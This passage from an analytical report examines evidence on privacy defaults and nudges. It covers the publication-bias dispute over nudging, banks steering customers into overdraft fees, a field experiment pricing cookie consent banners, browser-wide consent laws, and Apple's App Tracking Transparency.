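Nudges that encouraged people to disclose data had a larger effect (0.33) than nudges that discouraged it (0.20). From a 50% baseline, these effects would raise disclosure to about 65% or lower it to about 41%. The exact gap is doubtful because an overall average of 0.32 is hard to reconcile with more than half of the interventions aiming to reduce disclosure. If the difference is real, a company that wants data has an easier task than a designer trying to protect it. Neither figure measures whether people were better off, since Ioannou and colleagues counted an effect as positive when it was in the direction the original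 researchers predicted.

### The dispute over publication bias

If researchers mostly publish studies of nudges that worked, the average effect in published studies will be too high. Ioannou and colleagues found some signs of this bias for every type of privacy nudge, but the main argument about it concerns nudges in general.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on topics ranging from diet to finance. It reported an average *d* of 0.43 (0.45 in some accounts) and described the publication bias as moderate. Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) estimated the corrected average at 0.04, and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney et al., 2022) estimated it at −0.01.

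Nobody can count unpublished studies, so corrections for publication bias rely on a model. Szaszi and colleagues' model estimates how much more likely some results, such as positive ones, are to be published than others, such as negative ones. It then calculates what the average effect would be if all of them had been published. Maier and colleagues averaged the estimates from several models, including one of this type.

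*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published on the website Replication Index in September 2026, criticised both corrections. The models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Of the published effects, 91% are positive, with many near zero and a long tail of larger ones. To fit half a bell curve to these, the models have to infer many negative effects that nobody published. But the published record would look the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some worked well, so it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

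According to the critique, the corrected models also still imply large differences between nudges' effects, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in Maier and colleagues' analysis and 0.5 in Szaszi and colleagues'. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the implied average effects are 0.26 and 0.44. These averages offer designers limited reassurance, because the positive effects in any set have a positive average even if the whole set averages zero, and a designer does not know beforehand whether a new nudge will work in the intended direction.

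*RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by government nudge units. On average, nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. Selective publication probably accounts for part of that gap, though academics and governments may also test different nudges on different people. Either way, someone planning a large programme should expect an effect closer to the government figure.

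A near-zero average across such varied nudges is weak evidence about defaults in particular. Even if the corrected models are right, their bell curves imply that about 10% to 19% of nudges have a true effect above 0.43, and defaults could be among them. Selective publication may also have inflated the average for defaults, 0.68. The organ-donation replication is better evidence because its researchers fixed their analysis in advance, and it found a real but much smaller effect. Together, these results suggest that defaults usually have some effect, that the published averages exaggerate it, and that the setting is a better guide to its size than any single average.

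*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that the effect of a nudge also depends on whether people already want the preset option, but not on whether they know they are being nudged. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that defaults do not push everyone equally, but it also suggests that disclosing a nudge gives people little protection from it.

### When a company wants people to leave

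In most experiments, nobody tries to persuade participants to change the default. Willis asked what happens when a company controls the screen where customers can change a default and loses money if they keep it. Her main example is bank overdrafts.

An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fee. Most American banks used to do this automatically. Since 2010, federal rules have barred them from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has agreed to the service. By default, therefore, the payment fails and the customer pays no fee.

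Regulators had good reason to want people to keep that default. In 2006, the typical fee was $27 and the typical overdrawn card payment was $20. For a customer who repaid within a week, that equaled an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of the fees. Citing research on retirement savings, the regulators expected most people to keep the default. They required banks to obtain active consent, explain the service in a separate notice, and offer the same account terms to customers who declined.

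Banks responded by using each cause of default effects to move customers out of the default. They made staying more tiresome than leaving. According to Willis's summary for the blog Credit Slips, *When Nudges Fail* (2013), customers could stop the repeated calls and emails only by accepting the service. Some had to get past a screen about overdrafts before they could bank online. New customers had to tick one of two boxes, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. One bank urged people to "STAY PROTECTED", as though they already had the coverage and could lose it. Several made their own recommendation by telling customers that most members preferred the service.

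In a government study of a few large banks, 15% of all accounts had overdraft coverage by the end of 2010, compared with 45% of accounts with more than ten overdrafts in the first half of that year. At the banks with the most sign-ups, 66% of these heavy users had it. The people the rule was meant to protect were thus the most likely to give up its protection. By 2012, some large banks were signing up over half of their new customers, and community banks that offered the service reported that 60% of all accounts had it. One estimate is that banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

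The default did not fail completely, since 85% of accounts at the large banks in the study still had it after several months of marketing, as did 55% of the heaviest users. The revenue figure also includes overdrafts on cheques, which the rule did not cover. Customers who often run out of money may also have the most use for the service, and Willis accepts that how people reached a decision does not show whether it was good for them. But in a 2012 survey of people who had overdrawn, more than 75% said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Many customers therefore probably agreed to something they did not want.

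Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail under four conditions:

- A company has a strong enough motive to oppose it.
- The company can reach people when they are able to leave.
- The options are confusing.
- People are unsure what they want.

Confusion and uncertainty also help a default hold when nobody opposes it, so the company's interests matter a great deal. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when workers save, and in one study automatic enrolment nearly doubled participation among new employees, to over 85%. Companies can be just as effective at defending a default they like. When American telephone companies sold a wiring maintenance plan separately, 44% of customers bought it, compared with over 80% who had it when it was included unless they removed it.

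Credit card issuers, like banks that offer overdrafts, need a customer's agreement before they can charge for spending over the limit, but other rules cap the card fees at roughly $35 a month. Most issuers decided that persuading customers to agree was no longer worth the expense. Limiting what a company can gain may therefore protect a default better than adding rules about how it must ask for consent.

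People sometimes leave a default they would have preferred because a company pressures them to. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that the effort of learning about the options can have the same effect. Some people who find a choice too complicated opt out without learning what they are giving up, rather than doing nothing, as is usually assumed. A high opt-out rate therefore does not prove that people had strong preferences.

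Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, applied her argument to online tracking and predicted that people would too readily keep a default that allows tracking and too readily leave one that forbids it. Many websites earn money from tracking, can ask for consent again at every visit, and can reward visitors who agree or turn away those who refuse. Most visitors know little about where their data go, and many want both privacy and the free services that tracking helps pay for, so her four conditions are all present.

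Willis doubts that it would be enough for regulators to restrict how websites ask for permission and make protective defaults harder to leave, because American free-speech law limits control over marketing and a default that is very hard to leave gives people little choice. In her account, the company that wants the data also designs the request. Apple's 2021 tracking rule separated these roles, since app developers want permission but Apple controls the dialog, so it offers a test of her second condition.

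## A field experiment that puts a price on consent banners

Website consent banners ask visitors about cookies, small files a site stores in the browser that can let the site or its advertisers recognise the visitor later. EU law requires consent for all cookies except those a site strictly needs, such as the one that keeps a user logged in. The share of popular European sites with a consent notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1% during 2018, the year the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, according to a count cited in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019).

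Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, asked which kind of consent banner leaves users best off, and whether they would do better without banners. They ran a field experiment and used an economic model to express the results in dollars. A revision with the same title, Lin (2026), appeared in January 2026 under one author's name. In it, the average number of sites a participant visited in a week is 54 instead of 53. The revision also adds a survey of other Americans and Europeans, but its dollar estimates are unchanged from October 2025.

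### Six banners at random

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and analysed data from 563 of them. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that could show its own banner on the first visit to a site, in place of any banner the site had. Participants could accept all cookies, refuse all but the necessary ones, choose among six categories on a settings page, or close the banner with an X.

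If the site had a consent form, the extension tried to find it and click the matching option. The choices therefore had real consequences, but only on sites that asked for consent, and many American sites do not. If the participant closed the banner, the extension did nothing and the site's default applied, which in the United States usually means accepting all cookies.

Participants first visited 20 sites that the researchers had chosen, from Facebook and Amazon to little-known ones, and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six banner designs at random for each new site, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers to different designs. The table shows the results for the week of ordinary browsing. The first row gives shares of all answers, and the other rows give differences from the first row in percentage points.

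| Banner design | Accepted all | Refused all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with all three buttons alike | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Refuse" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" at the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Refuse" at the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

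When users answered the neutral banner on the 20 assigned sites, they accepted everything 65% of the time, refused everything 24% of the time and closed the banner 8% of the time. Hiding the "refuse" button on those sites cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points, or about three-quarters. Changing the order of the buttons had little effect, and greying out the alternatives as well as putting "accept" first had no measurable additional effect.

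Hiding either button made people less likely to choose that option. When "accept" took an extra click, fewer than one in five people accepted, and most of the others closed the banner instead of refusing. A designer who hides "accept" to protect privacy therefore also deters many people who would have accepted.

People often misunderstand what closing a banner does. In the final survey, 52.2% thought it meant refusing cookies, 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. On a typical American site, most people who close a banner to avoid tracking are tracked anyway. European regulators also disagree about what closing means. Lin reports that France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal, while Italy and Sweden treat it as no decision.

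The researchers also varied how often the banners appeared, to look for consent fatigue. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes, which meant on 53% of the sites they visited. The rest saw one at most once every 60 minutes, or on 30% of sites. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Lin calls this result precise, but it rules out only effects larger than about 7 percentage points, and hiding the "refuse" button changed acceptance by less than that. The experiment also did not test what happens when people see a banner on every site. Participants did close more banners as the week went on, perhaps because they were losing interest in the study.

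### Four dollars a week

During ordinary browsing, people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner. Farronato and colleagues multiplied this by the 53 different sites that participants visited in an average week, and valued the time at the average American wage of $36 an hour:

53 × 7.34 seconds ≈ 389 seconds, or about 6.5 minutes

6.5 ÷ 60 × $36 ≈ $3.90.

With the revised figure of 54 sites, the cost is $3.96, so both versions round it to $4.

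This calculation assumes that every site shows a banner and that users answer it again each week. In the experiment, banners appeared on only 41% of the sites people visited, and a site that stores an earlier answer doesn't need to show the banner again. A few heavy users also raise the average. The median participant visited 39 sites, which gives a cost of about $2.90. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out annoyance, which may bother people more than the lost seconds.

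### From clicks to dollars

To compare banners with policies that the experiment didn't test, the researchers built a model of how people choose. They estimated how much people value an option from how often people pick it, and how much people dislike an extra click from how many give up an option when it requires one. If an extra click stops most people who would have refused, they probably didn't value refusing much more than avoiding that click.

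Clicking through to the settings took 4.07 seconds on average. For someone who earns $42 an hour and visits 54 sites a week, that time is worth about $2.60 a week. Once a click has a dollar cost, the model can be used to estimate the value of accepting or refusing in dollars too. The result is the consumer surplus, the value users get from an outcome minus what it costs them.

The model divides users into three groups. "Acceptors" (45%) strongly prefer to accept, "rejectors" (18%) strongly prefer to refuse, and "discerners" (37%) lean towards accepting but are more willing to pick categories. The table shows the estimated surplus in dollars per user per week. "Clear" banners show all three buttons.

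| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" hidden, closing means accepting | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Clear banner, closing means refusing | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Clear banner, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and everyone knows what closing means | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| Browser accepts everything for everyone | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
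| Browser refuses everything for everyone | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| Each user makes one choice for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

The researchers call the first row the American status quo and the second the European norm. Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the model sets the value of refusing at zero for convenience. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, put the gain from a browser-wide choice at 150%, and the summary on Lin's website also uses that figure. It appears to come from dividing 6.63 by 2.65. A different zero point would change the percentage but not the $3.98 gain.

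That gain has three parts:

gain from a browser-wide choice = time saved − value of choosing site by site + cost of mistakes avoided.

Each of them can be calculated from the table. Since refusing has a value of zero, the $4.98 for a browser that refuses everything is the value of the time saved. Mistakes about closing the banner cost $0.24, the difference between the two clear banners on which closing means accepting. A user who knows what closing means gets $2.89 from banners and would get $1.65 from a single choice, not counting the time saved (6.63 − 4.98), so choosing site by site is worth $1.24. The total is 4.98 − 1.24 + 0.24 = 3.98.

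A browser-wide choice works better because it saves users a lot of time and loses little of the benefit of choosing site by site. Even discerners, who gain most from choosing site by site, are better off with it. This is plausible if most people give much the same answer everywhere, and in the experiment people differed from each other far more than sites did. But the drafts differ on how consistent individuals were. In the October 2025 version, 30.8% of participants varied their answers to the neutral banner, compared with 53.5% in an earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024).

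The conclusion does not depend on valuing time at a full wage. Lin calculates that a browser-wide choice would still be better than the best ordinary banner unless people valued their time at less than $3.10 an hour or could answer a banner in 0.64 seconds. Based on the table, the threshold seems less extreme. The gain would disappear if the value of the time saved fell from $4.98 to about $1.00, which corresponds to about 1.5 seconds per banner or $7 an hour. People take much longer than that to answer a banner, so the browser-wide choice is better by either calculation.

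The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers estimated each person's hourly wage from household income, which overstates it for anyone who lives with another earner. Their follow-up survey also asked people to put a monthly price on having a browser-wide tool instead of their preferred banner. The average was $3.37 among people asked what they would pay, and $23.82 among those asked what payment they would need to go without their preferred option. The model's estimate of $3.98 a week is about $17 a month, which is closer to the higher figure, although Lin describes the model's estimates as closer to what people would pay.

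No participant used a browser-wide setting. The model assumes that the screen would be clear and that everyone would answer it. If everyone's browser accepted everything instead, the average user would still do better than with any banner, but rejectors would do worse than with a clear banner where closing it means refusing.

### What closing a banner should mean

Among clear banners, "closing means accepting" is worth 7 cents a week more than "closing means refusing". Most participants would accept if they answered, so acceptance is the better guess when somebody closes a banner without deciding. The researchers inferred what people intended from their beliefs about what closing does, and estimated that about 62% of ordinary visits would end in acceptance and 30% in refusal.

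Whether accepting on behalf of people who close a banner benefits them overall depends on how much each person gains or loses, as well as how many gain. Suppose 100 people close a banner, of whom 65 would each gain 2 cents from accepting and 35 would each lose 3 cents. Accepting for all of them produces a net gain of 25 cents (130 − 105). If the 35 would each lose 4 cents instead, it produces a net loss of 10 cents (130 − 140), even though 65 people still gain.

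The model's result is almost this close. Changing the default from accepting to refusing costs acceptors 26 cents a week and discerners 35 cents, but gains rejectors $1.03. Weighted by the size of each group, the average change is

0.45 × (−0.26) + 0.18 × 1.03 + 0.37 × (−0.35) ≈ −0.06,

which matches the 7 cents apart from rounding. If rejectors made up about 23% of users instead of 18%, the two defaults would be equally good. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

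Both versions also describe people's beliefs inconsistently. The survey found that 52% thought closing the banner meant refusing and 22% thought it meant accepting, but the section on the model reverses these shares. This may be only a slip in the text. But if the calculation used the reversed shares, it undercounted the people who close a banner to refuse and are tracked anyway, and the resulting error could easily be larger than 7 cents.

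So the study is weak evidence that closing a banner should mean accepting, but much better evidence against hiding the "refuse" button. Hiding it costs the average user about 60 cents a week compared with either clear banner, and costs rejectors at least $2.50. In the follow-up survey, 95.3% of people preferred a banner that showed the button.

### Do people who accept want to be tracked?

The model assumes that people choose what is good for them when a banner is clear and they know what closing it does. Jin asked whether an acceptance rate of 61% to 65% is too high to reflect real preferences, given how much concern about privacy people express in surveys. They may accept because they fear a site will work badly if they refuse, rather than because they see any benefit in tracking. She also noted that users never learn exactly what a company does with their data after they consent, so they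 have little chance to correct a mistake.

Participants' explanations partly support her. Asked why they had accepted cookies, 38.6% said they trusted the site, 21.9% said it was easier and 17.6% wanted the site to work well. Fewer than 4% said they did not know what cookies do, and most could name a benefit and a drawback. But people can know that cookies personalize advertising without knowing which companies receive their data. In the few answers where participants chose individual categories, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions and only 7% allowed advertising cookies. These participants may be unusual, but their choices suggest that someone who clicks "accept all" may be allowing cookies they would refuse if asked about them separately.

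The earlier study by Utz and colleagues also found that people consent because they mistakenly believe the site will otherwise shut them out. They tested consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months, in three experiments on the notice's position, choices and wording. More than 100 visitors answered a follow-up survey, and this belief was a common reason for consenting.

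The two studies found very different acceptance rates. When cookies were off by default, fewer than 0.1% of the German visitors allowed them for every purpose. More may have been willing, but visitors could ignore the notice and go on shopping, and allowing everything could mean switching on several categories or companies one at a time. In the American experiment, the page faded to grey behind the banner, and people could accept everything with one click. Utz and colleagues also found that visitors refused more often when a notice offered more choices. Both studies therefore suggest that an acceptance rate reflects the effort each answer takes as much as what people want.

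Few real notices at the time offered an easy way to refuse. Utz and colleagues sampled 1,000 notices from popular European sites in August 2018 and found that 57.4% used design to steer visitors towards accepting, and only 3.2% showed both an "accept" and a "decline" button. The October 2025 version of the American paper also cited them as finding obstruction in 78.5% of banners, but the January revision omits that figure.

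### Other people's data and an unusual sample

The surplus counts only effects on the person who answers the banner. Lin acknowledges that companies can use one person's data to draw conclusions about others, but leaves this out of the model. If people close 22% of the banners on 54 sites a week, the default decides for about 12 of those sites. Accepting on those 12 leaves the user better off by 7 cents in total, so rejecting becomes the better default if tracking costs other people more than about 0.6 cents per site.

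Harm to others would matter less when comparing banners with a browser-wide choice. In the model, acceptors and discerners would both set their browsers to accept everything, so about 82% of users would allow tracking everywhere. With a clear banner on which closing means accepting, sites can track about 83% of visits. Tracking is almost the same in both cases, so the main difference is the time people save with a browser-wide choice.

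The participants had also agreed to let researchers record their browsing for $7.50, so the sample may have left out people who care a great deal about privacy. The follow-up survey was meant to check for this by comparing 320 of the original participants with 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. All three groups rated control over their information at about 4.4 out of 5, with the original participants only slightly lower than the other Americans. A browser-wide tool was also popular in all three groups. Overall, 73.3% thought it better than their preferred banner and another 9.3% thought it about as good.

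This is some reassurance, but all three groups came from Prolific, so the survey could not show how they differ from people who never join such a site. It also compared what people said, and in the experiment stated concern about privacy was only weakly related to people's choices. The ranking of defaults is the result most sensitive to who was sampled, since a few more rejectors would reverse it. The advantage of a browser-wide choice is less sensitive, because all three groups in the model benefit from it.

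### Browser-wide choices in law

Letting the browser answer consent requests for the user is an old idea. One such signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal backing. According to Farronato and colleagues, twelve American state privacy laws supported it by October 2025, and browsers including Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo could send it.

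The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) says that all desktop and mobile browsers must include such a signal by 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). California already required websites to respect opt-out signals, as another law firm, BCLP, explains in *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025), and the new law adds a duty for companies that make browsers.

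The Californian signal does less than the browser-wide choice in the model. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, defines it as a way to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal information. People can't use it to accept everything or allow only some categories, and they have to find the setting and turn it on. A signal about selling data also may not remove a banner that asks about cookies. Most of the gain in the model comes from the time people save when banners disappear, so California cannot count on a gain of $4 a week. The signal should mainly help people who want to refuse, because they would no longer have to opt out separately on every site.

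The EU's proposed reform of its privacy rules comes closer to the model. Under its Article 88b, users would set their preferences once, in a browser or other software, and in many cases a site would already have the answer and not need to show a banner (Security Point Break, May 2026). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems told Security Point Break that people had proposed versions of this for about two decades. He thinks the technology is easy and the obstacle is that some businesses depend on getting consent from people who would generally say no.

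Websites might also try to get around a browser-wide refusal, and Jin asked whether they would use new pop-ups or fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its settings and hardware instead of a cookie. New pop-ups would take up the time users had saved, and fingerprinting would let websites keep tracking users who had refused. She suggested that regulators might need to set minimum standards for the browser's own choice screen as well.

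Consumer surplus also leaves out businesses' losses, which users would share if free sites had less money to spend. Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026) estimates that browser-level consent in the EU would reduce advertisers' revenue by €40 billion to €50 billion, or 29% to 36%. The consultancy expects consent to fall when people get a single button for accepting or refusing everywhere, whereas the model predicts that 82% would accept. If the consultancy is right, either the model's estimates of many people's preferences are wrong, or people answer a general question about tracking differently from a banner on a site they are trying to use.

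## Apple's switch from opt-out to opt-in tracking

App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which Apple introduced with iOS 14.5 on 26 April 2021, requires apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track any adult who had not found the setting that stopped them. Apple made the change worldwide at once and wrote most of the request itself, so ATT shows what happens when a large population moves from opt-out to opt-in under nearly uniform conditions. Users can also refuse all apps with one switch, and their use of it gives some idea of how they might use the upcoming browser-wide choices.

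### What an app can do after a refusal

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that Apple calls the IDFA. Suppose a shoe shop's app and a weather app both send this number to the same advertising company. The company can then advertise the shop's shoes in the weather app and later find out whether the person who saw the ad bought them.

Since ATT, an app that requests the identifier receives only zeros until the user agrees, as Rijo (2026) explains in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*. The original dialog, which most of the world still sees, requests permission to "track" the user's activity across other companies' apps and websites, with the buttons "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". The developer chooses when to show the dialog and adds a short explanation of the purpose.

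*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) lists three groups that an app may not ask for permission to track: users under 18, users who have already refused that app, and users who have turned off "Allow Apps to Request to Track" in the phone's settings. That setting is on by default, so a person who wants to refuse all apps at once has to find it and turn it off.

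When a user refuses tracking, apps can't access the identifier, but some tracking remains possible. Apple gives each company a second identifier that works only within that company's apps, so a firm with several popular apps can still follow a user from one to another. Apple forbids fingerprinting, but in a 2022 study of 1,759 British apps, Kollnig and colleagues found that many could still collect the device information needed for fingerprinting (cited in Kraft et al.).

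### How far tracking fell

Kraft and colleagues measured the change using records from a platform that buys advertising space in apps. The records cover about 30 billion ad slots a day in 19 countries. They compared the 25 days before ATT with the six months from October 2021, when most iPhone users had updated. In the United States, the share of iPhone ad slots with a trackable user fell from 73% to 18%. On Android, which had no such rule, the share stayed at about 94%, so a general trend in the advertising market is unlikely to explain the drop.

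The average fall across the 19 countries was about 46 percentage points, and the smallest, in Indonesia, was about 24. The paper reports these falls as percentages, but they are consistent with its American result only if read as percentage points. Kraft and colleagues attribute part of the difference between countries to culture.

Koschella runs Kayzen, an advertising technology company with a stake in the costs of ATT. But the fall itself is hard to dispute. Kim, Andrews and Schweidel, whom the paper also cites, used a different measure and found that mobile tracking dropped by about 70%.

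The researchers also broke down the American figures for one day before ATT and one day near the end of their data. The table shows their percentages as numbers of users out of 100. Each user counts in proportion to the ads on offer in the apps they use, so heavy users of free apps count more.

| Of 100 American iPhone users | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18, so apps may not track them | 7 | 7 |
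| Blocked tracking for the whole phone | 19 | 43 |
| Could be asked, but the app did not ask | – | 3 |
| Refused the app's request | – | 30 |
| Trackable | 74 | 17 |

Only three people in 100 went untracked because nobody had asked them. Another 73 had refused tracking, compared with 19 a year earlier. Of those 73, 43 had turned off tracking requests for the whole phone and 30 had turned down a particular app.

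Most of the fall therefore came from people who refused once refusing was easy, rather than from people who did nothing. The old opt-out rate had been a poor guide to how many people would object if asked.

ATT also held up where the American overdraft rule had partly failed. One would expect this from Willis's conditions, because an app developer could ask people only once, through a dialog that Apple had mostly written.

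Farronato and colleagues forecast from their model that about 82% of users would tell their browser to accept everything. On iPhones, 46% of American adults, weighted by advertising, had used the device-wide switch to block all tracking requests within a year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the switch offered no way to accept everything. Still, people's clicks on cookie banners may be a poor guide to how they answer a question about tracking in general.

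### Why reports range from 4% to 50%

Soon after the launch, the analytics company Flurry reported that about 4% of American users had allowed tracking. Later industry figures, such as those from the measurement company AppsFlyer, are about 50%. Most of the gap arises because Flurry calculated its percentage from all its active users on the new version of iOS, including those no app had asked, while AppsFlyer included only people who saw a request.

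The 100 users in the table show how much this matters. By March 2022, 7 were too young and 43 had blocked all requests, which left 50. Apps had asked 47 of these, and 17 agreed. So the share who allowed tracking was

17 ÷ 100 = 17% of all users, or 17 ÷ 47 ≈ 36% of those asked.

In the first weeks, few apps had asked users for permission to track them. Suppose apps had asked only 11 of 100 users, and 4 had agreed. The opt-in rate would be 4% among all users but 36% among those asked. If instead apps had asked 47 of the 100 and half had agreed, the rate among those asked would be 50%, but companies could track fewer than 24 of the 100 users.

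The switch also changes who gets asked. If the 43 people who blocked all requests had refused each app separately, the same 17 would have allowed tracking, but the grant rate would have been 17 out of 90, or 19%. Consistent with this, Kraft and colleagues found that where more people left the switch on, a smaller share of those asked agreed. They suggest that privacy-minded people turn it off and so drop out of the count, or that repeated requests annoy people into turning it off.

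Later opt-in figures also need careful interpretation. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, gives a range of 11% to 15% after the launch and cites the measurement company Adjust for an industry average of 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year before. The three-point rise could equally mean that people mind tracking less, that developers ask at better moments, or that more of the people who would refuse have turned requests off.

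### The developer's sentence and Apple's dialog

DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell tested the part of the tracking request that developers write in *Ask App Not to Track* (2021). They first examined the 200 most popular free iPhone apps on 1 June 2021 and found that 91 asked to track users. About half of these requests promised better ads or a better experience, and 8% warned that the app might have to start charging.

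The researchers then recruited 950 iPhone owners through Mechanical Turk to try a news app on their own phones. When the app opened, it showed a copy of Apple's dialog with one of eight versions of the developer's sentence. A ninth group saw an explanatory page before the dialog.

The stated purpose made some difference. Half of the participants allowed tracking when told it would bring them better articles, compared with 35.7% when told it would serve ads outside the app. Positive and negative wording gave almost identical results, 42.3% and 42.2%. Participants who saw the threat of charges or the explanatory page agreed slightly less often than the others, but neither effect was significant.

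DeGiulio and colleagues conclude that a standard dialog leaves developers little room to manipulate people, but their experiment only weakly supports this. The nine groups averaged about 106 people, and a comparison between two groups of that size can easily miss a difference of 10 points. Tracking was also opt-in for every group, so the experiment could not measure how much privacy the opt-in rule itself protected.

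Changing Apple's part of the dialog had a clearer effect. In the first months of ATT, Apple personalised ads in its own App Store by default. Since September 2021 it has asked permission, but in a friendlier dialog that stresses the benefits, avoids the word "track" and makes the button for agreeing more prominent.

*ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury et al., 2024) compared Apple's consent dialog for its own ads with the ATT dialog in a survey of 11,000 iPhone owners in the United States and Britain. Each person saw one dialog, chosen at random and presented as coming from Apple or from a company such as Facebook, Nike or Walmart. 25% said they would agree to the dialog Apple uses for its own ads, compared with 13% for the ATT dialog, a difference of 12.4 points. The gap was much the same whichever company appeared to be asking, so trust in Apple does not explain it.

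Two of the five authors, Chowdhury and Deisenroth, work for Meta, which expected ATT to cost it about $10 billion in a year. Baviskar and Li are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sokol, at the University of Southern California, has consulted for Meta. The authors state that Meta did not fund the study. Random assignment makes the comparison credible despite these interests, but the dialogs differ in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the word "track". The choices were also hypothetical, and the 13% is well below the 36% that Kraft and colleagues recorded for real requests.

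The ATT dialog also misled people about location. Based on the paper's coefficients, about 75% of those who saw it wrongly believed that agreeing would share their location with the app, compared with about 65% of those who saw Apple's friendlier version. The word "track" made this mistake more common.

### Which dialog fits people's preferences better

Baviskar and colleagues argue that ATT leads people to act against their own preferences. Before showing the dialog, they asked half the participants whether they liked personalised ads. They report that the ATT dialog cut agreement by 15.1 percentage points among those who did, but that figure is the sum of two average effects for the whole sample. Their model's coefficients imply a much larger fall for this group, from about 62% to 32%.

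The same coefficients also reveal a benefit that the authors do not stress. Among people who disliked personalised ads or had no opinion, the ATT dialog cut agreement from about 14% to 7%. For these rates to match the overall results, about 24% of participants must have liked personalised ads. That is enough to estimate how 100 people would answer each dialog:

| Of 100 people | ATT dialog | Apple's dialog for its own ads |
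|---|---|---|
| Like personalised ads and agree | 8 | 15 |
| Like personalised ads but refuse | 16 | 9 |
| Do not say they like them but agree | 5 | 11 |
| Do not say they like them and refuse | 71 | 65 |

The ATT dialog produces 21 answers that conflict with the preferences people had stated, and Apple's friendlier dialog produces 20. The ATT warning leads some people who like personalised ads to refuse, while the friendlier wording leads some who don't like them to accept. Which dialog is better depends on whether sharing data unwillingly is worse than missing ads one would have liked.

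The count is rough because liking relevant ads is different from wanting companies to combine one's data, and someone with no opinion about the ads may have good reasons to agree. Still, it is a reason to doubt that either dialog simply reveals what people want, since both persuade as well as inform.

### Losses for advertisers and online sellers

Advertisers pay more to reach people they can recognise. Kraft and colleagues compared prices within the same American apps in February 2022 and found that a slot with a trackable user cost 51% more. If an untrackable slot costs 1, the average price after ATT relative to the price before was

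(0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1) ÷ (0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1) ≈ 0.79,

a fall of 21%. Across the 19 countries the average fall in revenue was about 15%. The researchers measured tracking before and after the change, but had prices only for a month after it. They therefore had to assume that the same premium applied before, and that ATT had not altered what advertisers would pay for users they could not track. If advertisers bid up the few trackable users who remained, the 21% is too high.

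ATT also hurt companies that buy advertising. Aridor and colleagues studied online sellers, many of which find customers through Facebook and Instagram. Meta can learn what kind of person buys a product by connecting purchases on the seller's site to the users who saw the ad, but it loses many of these connections when users refuse tracking. According to the University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*, Meta campaigns designed to produce purchases received 36.6% fewer clicks on average after ATT, and smaller firms lost significant revenue.

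The main difficulty is that online shopping was changing anyway in 2021 as shops reopened after the pandemic, and sellers that relied on Meta may have been more exposed to that change than others. These sellers' losses also don't necessarily mean that shoppers were worse off, since some will have bought the same thing elsewhere.

### Apps stayed free but may collect more data

If advertising brings in less money, developers might abandon their apps, neglect them or start charging for them, so stronger privacy protection could indirectly leave users worse off. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, looked for such effects in data on every app in Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change. They matched similar apps in the two stores and compared how each group developed.

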